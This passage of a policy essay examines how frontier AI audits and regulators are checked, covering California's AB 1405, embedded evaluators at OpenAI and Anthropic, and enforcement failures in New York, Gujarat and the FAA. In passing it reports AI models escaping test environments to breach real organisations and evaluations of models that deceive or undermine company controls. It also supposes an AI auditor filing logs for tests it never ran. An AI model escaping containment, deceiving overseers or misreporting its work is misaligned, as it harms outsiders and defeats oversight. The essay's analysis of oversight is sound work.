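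The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory across the United States. An independent organisation would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols meet a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk". CBS News reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

That standard needs a numerical limit on risk. Suppose one auditor accepts a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion catastrophe and another accepts only 0.1%. The expected harm is $10 million a year under the first and $1 million under the second. Unless Congress or a regulator sets the limit, the auditors will decide how much risk the public bears, and a developer that can choose its auditor will prefer the more lenient one.

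The White House Accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports from both the team and the auditor. It sets no qualifications or independence standards for the auditor and doesn't require anyone to publish the results, as National Law Review points out. No agency supervises it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A company could arguably comply by hiring a friendly consultant and sending the report to its own directors.

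### Testing AB 1405 against the six abuses

AB 1405 contains California's most detailed rules for auditors. To register, a firm must list its certifications and the laws it audits under, describe its services, and supply an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. The firm has 90 days to report any change that makes its published information materially wrong or incomplete.

The independence rules are stricter. An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for what is being audited. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. In each report, the auditor must state what it examined, what it found, what the developer should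 fix and what the audit couldn't establish.

A firm that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The table compares the rules with the abuses that the economic models describe.

| Abuse | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Ten years of records and a signed report | Nobody routinely repeats the tests or plants flaws |
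| Bribery | The ban on interests that impair objectivity | The developer can still choose and pay the auditor |
| Extortion | The agency can investigate a complaint | A developer may pay to avoid a public dispute |
| Framing | Findings need supporting documents | No second auditor checks the evidence |
| Capture | The 12-month rule | Auditors can hope for repeat business or a later job |
| Leaking or trading on secrets | The conflict rule could exclude shareholders | Secrecy depends on contracts and other laws |

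Keeping records for ten years helps only if the records are true, and the SEC says BF Borgers's working papers were false. An AI auditor could also file logs for tests it never ran, and California's rules don't provide for anyone to rerun a sample of the tests.

The 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor. An engineer who leaves a developer in January 2028 could audit her old team in January 2029. The rule doesn't cover an auditor who approves a developer's model in March and starts work there in April, although the agency might treat the job offer as a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

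The conflict rule could disqualify almost every auditor if read literally, because an auditor paid by a developer has a financial interest in pleasing it. The agency will probably read the rule more narrowly. It would also have to decide how to treat work that helps a developer improve its models, since a firm that debugs a training run and then assesses the resulting model is evaluating its own work.

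AB 1405 may not apply to much of the auditing now under way. It covers audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that investigates whether a model deceives its developer isn't necessarily auditing those controls, so it might never have to register.

### What California's experts recommended

The executive order also asked for advice, due by 16 November, on stronger laws. The state developed its recommendations with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, one of the main advocates of licensed private regulators. Under the recommendations described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models.

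The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own. Of all the proposals, this is the most similar to the Gujarat reform. Licensed IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

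These changes would address the two biggest gaps in AB 1405, since a developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor or keep bad findings to itself. But a captured or lazy auditor could still give regulators an unredacted report with no findings. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters mentions repeat audits or planted flaws.

One of the experts' recommendations could work against the others. They propose partly funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit. The surcharge would give developers that have some say over an audit's depth another reason to choose a shallow one.

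None of this is law yet. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators currently get their deepest access through voluntary agreements. Until recently, they usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a nonprofit when it began evaluating models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

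Apollo sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it's true that a test of a finished model can't show what an earlier version did inside the company.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

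Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
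|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the systems that monitor models | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can meet |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
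| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Only Anthropic describes its arrangement as employee-like. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models and a selection of internal tests. They can ask OpenAI for more, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends.

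Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the evaluators are good choices doing valuable work, but that the agreements break Altman's promise. That seems right based on the published terms.

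The rules for talking to staff are a particular weakness. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't report a manager unnoticed. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a company that can tell who complained can silence complaints with a threat it never has to carry out.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, since its work is supposed to help OpenAI debug its training. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is a good sign, but an evaluator has a strong reason to stay on friendly terms with a client that might buy it.

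### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

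Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knows control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

The companies have secrets to protect, since an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could tell a rival. One rule under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely but capture more likely, because an evaluator that offended its only host would lose all its access, rather than the quarter it would lose if it had four hosts.

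Some of the signed terms make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency".

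Readers still can't tell why OpenAI refused. Suppose it declines to confirm 30 statements, 27 because they reveal trade secrets and three because they are embarrassing. Readers who assume every refusal hides something embarrassing will be wrong 90% of the time, but if they ignore the refusals they will miss all three embarrassing statements. Someone who can see the originals has to decide which reason applies to each statement.

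Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can appeal to it in a dispute. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but not of the organisation under review. It will also be the only body outside the company's management sure to receive Transluce's findings on internal-only models, though risks from those models are a main reason for embedding evaluators.

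METR has found another way to show a developer's influence on a review. When it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic agreed to revise the report. Publishing both versions takes almost no extra work, and a regulator could require it of every auditor.

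### Money, access and friends

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

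An evaluator that works for free still depends on the developer for access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose bill became AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about whether companies will let them back in. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR employee Rif Saurous described "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships.

METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face review after feedback from OpenAI. They said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged, with unusual candor, that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this shaped some of their decisions about the report. METR had refused payment from OpenAI, so a fee can't explain its caution.

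The review was also short of time. OpenAI first planned two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at a minute each would take almost 1,200 hours, while three people working ten-hour days on site for six days would have a total of 180 hours.

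The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, though they rated the agents' judgment as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team disclosed this reliance and had little choice, so it wasn't shirking, but the agents are another monitor that somebody has to check.

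Personal ties are harder to remove than fees. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest. A rule against social ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. But a legal right of access, which bank supervisors have and METR lacks, would stop the company from ending an inconvenient review.

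### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with external assessors. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

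The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a message to an evaluator could also contain information that the sender wasn't allowed to share. But the dismissals can discourage others from talking even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones.

Suppose an employee thinks telling an evaluator about a skipped safeguard carries a 10% risk of dismissal, and that losing the job would cost them $1 million. Speaking up then has an expected cost of $100,000 and brings no financial reward. An explicit list of what employees may tell evaluators would lower the risk for those who keep to it. The California recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

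### Tests that harmed outsiders

An honest and careful auditor can still do damage. In 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability got out of environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI developers, ran some of these tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test.

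The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from the tests. In the economic model, the cost of detection should therefore include the expected harm to outsiders. If a test costs $100,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of an escape that does $100 million of damage, the expected damage is another $100,000, so the total cost is twice what the developer pays. As in Polinsky and Shavell's example, more misconduct is worth tolerating when detection costs more.

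Making tests safer is usually better than running fewer of them. If $20,000 of extra containment cut the chance of an escape to one in 10,000, the total cost would fall from $200,000 to $130,000. But a contractor with $5 million in assets wouldn't buy the containment, because it can't lose more than its assets and would therefore save only $4,500 on average. The developer could pay for the containment, or a legislature could make developers share liability for tests they commission.

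A firm that ran a faulty test also has a reason to play down the failure, and AB 1405's ban on evaluating one's own work suggests that someone else should investigate. Anthropic brought in METR to look at its incidents. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices and the protection doesn't create a gap in liability. Containment would be an obvious practice to include.

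### How much assurance the current audits provide

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels can be used to judge these arrangements. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and needs more access, which can include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this the highest level reached in practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor must also check what auditors at lower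 levels assume, such as whether the records they receive are complete. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. The evaluators will see training data and unreleased models, more than in ordinary pre-release testing, but each examines a narrow subject and OpenAI controls much of the access. METR's work at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if METR's access proves as broad as an employee's. Neither arrangement can rule out deliberate concealment. For example, an auditor that meets only approved staff could work for years without meeting the person who knows about a hidden training run.

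Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027, and a model that OpenAI trains in February could make the audit's conclusions obsolete. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would also combine periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents and with continuous automated monitoring.

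They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to check the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialties. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

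AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are. If most of the money came from AI companies, the people assessing the auditors would have the same reason to please developers as the auditors do. A compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB would weaken that incentive.

Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would supervise. Their support suggests that the proposal is workable, and auditors that expect to pass inspections benefit from being inspected. But established firms can also benefit from accreditation rules that keep new competitors out, which would harm a field already short of auditors. The government that approves the standards would have to watch for such rules.

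## Who checks the public regulator?

A government that approves auditing standards, licenses auditors or tests models itself is also a monitor, so somebody has to check it. A company can replace an auditor it finds too strict, but it can't replace a public regulator, so the regulator doesn't need to please companies to get its next contract. The regulator can also demand documents and punish anyone who withholds them. But it depends on politicians for its budget and often for its leadership, and a company it treats badly can only sue, lobby or leave the country.

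Public regulators can fail because they have too few people, because they side with the companies (capture), or because officials misuse the discretion the law gives them. All three can produce the same statistics. If a regulator punishes two of 100 violators, it may have the staff for only two cases, it may not want to offend the other 98, or it may have picked those two because they criticised a minister. A bigger budget would help only in the first case, and in the third it would let officials punish more critics.

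### Too few people, or too little effort

New York City requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the state comptroller published an audit of its enforcement in December 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

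The comptroller's staff tested the department as a principal might test an auditor. They phoned the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one.

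The effects of these failures multiply. Suppose all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found. The department then catches about 6% of the problems it reviews. If only a quarter of complaints reach it, a complaint about a real violation has about a 1.5% chance of leading to a finding. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, so for a violation that lasts 100 days, the expected penalty after a complaint is about $2,200, out of a possible $150,000. Fixing the hotline alone would raise the expected penalty to about $8,800. If the department instead reviewed cases as thoroughly as the comptroller did, the expected penalty would rise to $37,500.

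The department blamed limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread violations. But an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them is unlikely to have such evidence. Limited resources explain only part of the failure, because the department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the true number of violations could be higher still. All 32 companies in the comparison had published an audit, so it leaves out any that should have published one and didn't.

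The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The comptroller had no power to make the department act, though criticism could embarrass it. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

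Better-known regulators are short of staff too. According to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026), a government watchdog concluded in February 2026 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee safety risks in United Airlines' maintenance. For AI, Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies use their scarce experts on the most sensitive model tests and let private firms do most governance and security audits. The regulator would still need people to supervise those firms.

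### Where the extra inspections go

Hiring more inspectors doesn't help much if they visit the wrong places. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with Gujarat's pollution regulator in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which reports a different experiment from the one on private auditors. About half of the 960 plants received extra visits, which more than doubled their inspections. The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect, but it had to assign the extra visits at random, according to the research centre J-PAL.

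The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues think the random visits were poorly targeted, because those visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how plants were chosen, so the researchers used a model to separate the two effects. In the model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations that use key numbers from the experiment, inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

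A hypothetical example shows how such a gain could arise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are serious violators, and tips lead the regulator to suspect 200 companies, including 60 of the violators. On average, 100 random inspections would find 10 violators, while 100 inspections of suspects would find 30. But the other 40 violators would never be inspected, and they might work out that the regulator inspects only suspects.

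Even the Gujarat regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Incident reports and whistleblowers could help an AI regulator identify which developers are breaking the rules. Without them, its choice of whom to inspect might be little better than random.

### Boeing's certifiers

Regulators short of staff can let companies do some of the checking, but this can lead to regulatory capture. The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to inspect and certify aircraft on its behalf, but Boeing pays them.

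After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which investigates the department and its agencies, reviewed the aircraft's certification. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But until after the first crash, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight control software that contributed to both. The inspector general also found that the certification arrangement didn't ensure the certifiers were independent enough of Boeing. A reviewer who checked only whether the FAA had followed its procedures would have missed these problems.

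*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "regulatory capture". The inspector general's findings partly support this, but they also include outdated guidance, poor communication, and engineers who struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing. Capture and lack of capacity probably reinforced each other. A regulator that stops doing the technical work may lose the knowledge it needs to question the company.

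The FAA later stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 because of production problems. In a report on that production, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations. According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, one was to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it could certify aircraft again. The committee also noted continued reports that Boeing's certifiers were under undue pressure.

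From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA certified some of these aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA 2025). AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that after eight months, the two sets of inspections had produced comparable findings. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA 2026).

Comparing Boeing's results with the FAA's is much better than taking Boeing's word, but it is a weak test of whether Boeing misses rare faults. If each side inspected 200 aircraft and 2% had a serious fault, FAA inspectors who missed nothing would find four on average, and Boeing staff who missed half would find two. That difference could easily arise by chance. The certifiers also knew when it was their turn, so they may have been unusually careful. Unannounced rechecks would be a better test now that Boeing has its authority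 back.

An AI regulator could face a similar choice if it let a developer's own safety team run the required tests. To know whether to trust the results, the regulator would need enough testers of its own to rerun some of the tests.

### A monitor that causes delays

A monitor with real power can do harm by withholding its approval. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues studied this in Punjab, Pakistan, in an experiment published in 2021. It involved about 600 officials who bought everyday supplies for government offices and needed a government monitor's approval for their purchases. The researchers gave some officials more authority, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the monitor could demand. They offered others performance bonuses, and gave some officials both.

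Giving officials more authority cut the prices they paid by about 9% without lowering quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but worked where the monitor did not cause delays. So whether officials need more freedom or stronger incentives depends partly on how the monitor behaves. A government that sees only high prices might add more approvals, which could make things worse.

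VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. That approach suits dangerous AI models less well than office supplies, because a government can recover from overpaying for paper but a later audit can't undo a catastrophe.

Some approvals before release may therefore be necessary, but they give officials a lot of power. For a developer that makes €27 million profit a day, a 30-day delay costs about €800 million. An official who can cause that delay without giving a reason could demand favours that have nothing to do with safety. A fixed list of required evidence, a deadline and written reasons for any refusal would limit this power. Automatic approval when the regulator misses the deadline could let a dangerous model through, so for the riskiest models it would be safer to let the developer go to court for a quick decision.

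### What a regulator gains from being strict

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) use a three-player game to study when a regulator will bother to enforce the rules. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to be strict or lenient.

With one set of their numbers, a developer earns 4 when users adopt its AI. Making the AI safe costs it 0.5, and a strict regulator takes 1.5 from an unsafe developer. The regulator also earns 4 when users adopt AI, for instance from taxes on sales. Being strict costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. The government pays the regulator a reward, *r*, for catching an unsafe developer. The table shows what the regulator earns.

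| Users | Developer | Strict regulator | Lenient regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | Safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| Always adopt | Unsafe | 3 + *r* | 4 |
| Adopt only if the regulator is strict | Safe | 3.5 | 0 |
| Adopt only if the regulator is strict | Unsafe | 3 + *r* | 0 |

If users always adopt AI, a regulator without a reward does better by being lenient whatever developers do. If a share *d* of developers are unsafe, being strict is worthwhile only when

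3.5 + *d*(*r* − 0.5) > 4, or *d* > 0.5/(*r* − 0.5).

With a reward of 3, the regulator enforces the rules only if more than 20% of developers are unsafe. Raising the reward to 5.5 lowers this threshold to 10%. Some violations therefore persist, as in the inspection game.

If users adopt AI only under a strict regulator, the regulator has a reason to be strict even without a reward, because leniency earns it nothing. But users have to know how strict it is. New Yorkers could hardly have known how few problems their city's agency was finding until the comptroller repeated its work. Publishing such audits may therefore show users how strict an agency is, as well as embarrass it. Public trust also isn't enough if enforcement is expensive. If being strict costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator facing only safe developers loses 1 by being strict and nothing by being lenient.

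Buscemi and colleagues then had AI models play the three roles, using GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. In single-round games where users' trust depended on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o users tended to adopt the AI, regulators to be strict and developers to build safely. Under the same conditions, Mistral Large users showed little trust. GPT-4o regulators were strict more often when the reward for catching violators was higher, at least when users' trust didn't depend on reputation.

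The payoff table can show that an argument about incentives is consistent and help identify what a legislature would need to change. The simulations provide almost no evidence about how real officials behave. Nobody measured the payoffs at an actual agency, and replacing one AI model with another changed the result. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices may have reflected both the payoffs and information about real regulation in its training data.

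### Who can review AI regulators

The table lists some of the public bodies that already monitor AI developers, auditors or chip exports. Some reviewers can overturn a decision, while others can only report on it.

| Body | Main powers | Who chooses its leaders | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Evaluating models and demanding access; the Commission can impose fines | The Commission | EU Court of Justice, European Court of Auditors, European Ombudsman, European Parliament |
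| Attorneys general of California and New York | Suing developers under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Voters | Courts, legislatures, California's state auditor, New York's comptroller |
| California's Government Operations Agency | Designating IVOs and registering auditors | The governor | Courts, the state auditor, the legislature |
| US government's AI testing centre | Testing models that developers agree to share | The administration | The Commerce Department's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, Congress |
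| Bureau of Industry and Security | Inspecting exports and penalising exporters | The president, with the Senate's consent | The same three, and courts |

Most public regulators could have too few staff. In 2025 the European Commission said that its AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they also work on research and industrial policy. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing alone could take hundreds of people.

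Courts are mainly a check on regulators that are too harsh. A company that receives an unjustified fine has the money and the motive to sue. If the regulator wrongly approves a dangerous model, the people at risk may never find out. Even if they do, American courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling. State auditors, comptrollers and inspectors general are better placed to notice leniency because they can reopen cases that nobody has complained about.

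Informal pressure, such as the US government's apparent request to limit access to GPT 5.6, can escape review by both courts and auditors. A company that agrees to a request has no formal order to challenge, and the officials may leave few records to examine. A legislature could require officials to put such requests in writing and report them, confidentially if necessary, to a committee or inspector general.

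Proposals in Congress differ on when a judge should get involved. Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill would let officials act on their own, while Anthropic's draft would require them to persuade a federal judge first. Prior approval protects companies better, because a court that overturns a shutdown a month later can't bring back the customers a company lost. But it delays action in an emergency. A compromise would let officials stop a system for 48 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

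A reviewer also needs protection from the people it reviews. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the 737 MAX crashes. American presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. New York's comptroller is better protected because voters elect the comptroller separately from the governor, and neither the governor nor the mayor of New York City can fire the comptroller. An elected reviewer may still go easy on political allies or be hard on rivals.

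Reviewing AI regulators will often be harder than reviewing how New York enforced its hiring law, where the comptroller could read published audits and compare them with the legal requirements. A reviewer judging whether the EU AI Office was right to accept a developer's tests for biological weapons risk would need access to those tests and someone qualified to assess them. Few people are qualified, and the regulator may already employ some of them.

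### Discretion or fixed rules

Supporters of discretion can point to Gujarat, where inspectors were better than random selection at identifying the dirtiest plants. Discretion also lets a regulator respond to events that legislators didn't foresee. A rule might require inspectors to spend the same number of days at every developer, even after one of them had lost control of an AI agent. And a company that knows the regulator's tests in advance can prepare for them, as KPMG did using stolen inspection lists.

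The best argument for fixed rules is that they expose favouritism and neglect. A missed inspection is obvious under a fixed schedule, as in Wagner and Knoepfle's model. If officials may inspect whenever they think it necessary, they can ignore a politically connected company for years and call it a judgement about risk. Developers also know what they have to do to get approval when the rules are fixed.

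A regulator can choose most inspections itself and draw the rest at random. In the invented example with 1,000 companies, 80 inspections of suspects would find 24 violators on average and 20 random ones would find two. The total of 26 is four fewer than if the regulator chose all 100. In return, every company faces some chance of an inspection, and an outside reviewer can test the regulator's judgement. If the inspections it chooses find violations 30% of the time and the random ones 10%, its discretion is useful. If the rates are similar over several years, the regulator may have poor information or be avoiding certain companies. A frontier AI regulator would have too few developers for this comparison, but it could apply the method to individual safety tests or, for chip inspections, to data centres.

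Officials have less reason for discretion once an inspector has found a violation. They still need some freedom to treat a late form differently from a concealed test result. But if the regulator had to publish penalty ranges and explain in writing any decision outside them, it would be harder for officials to fine one company and excuse another for the same breach.
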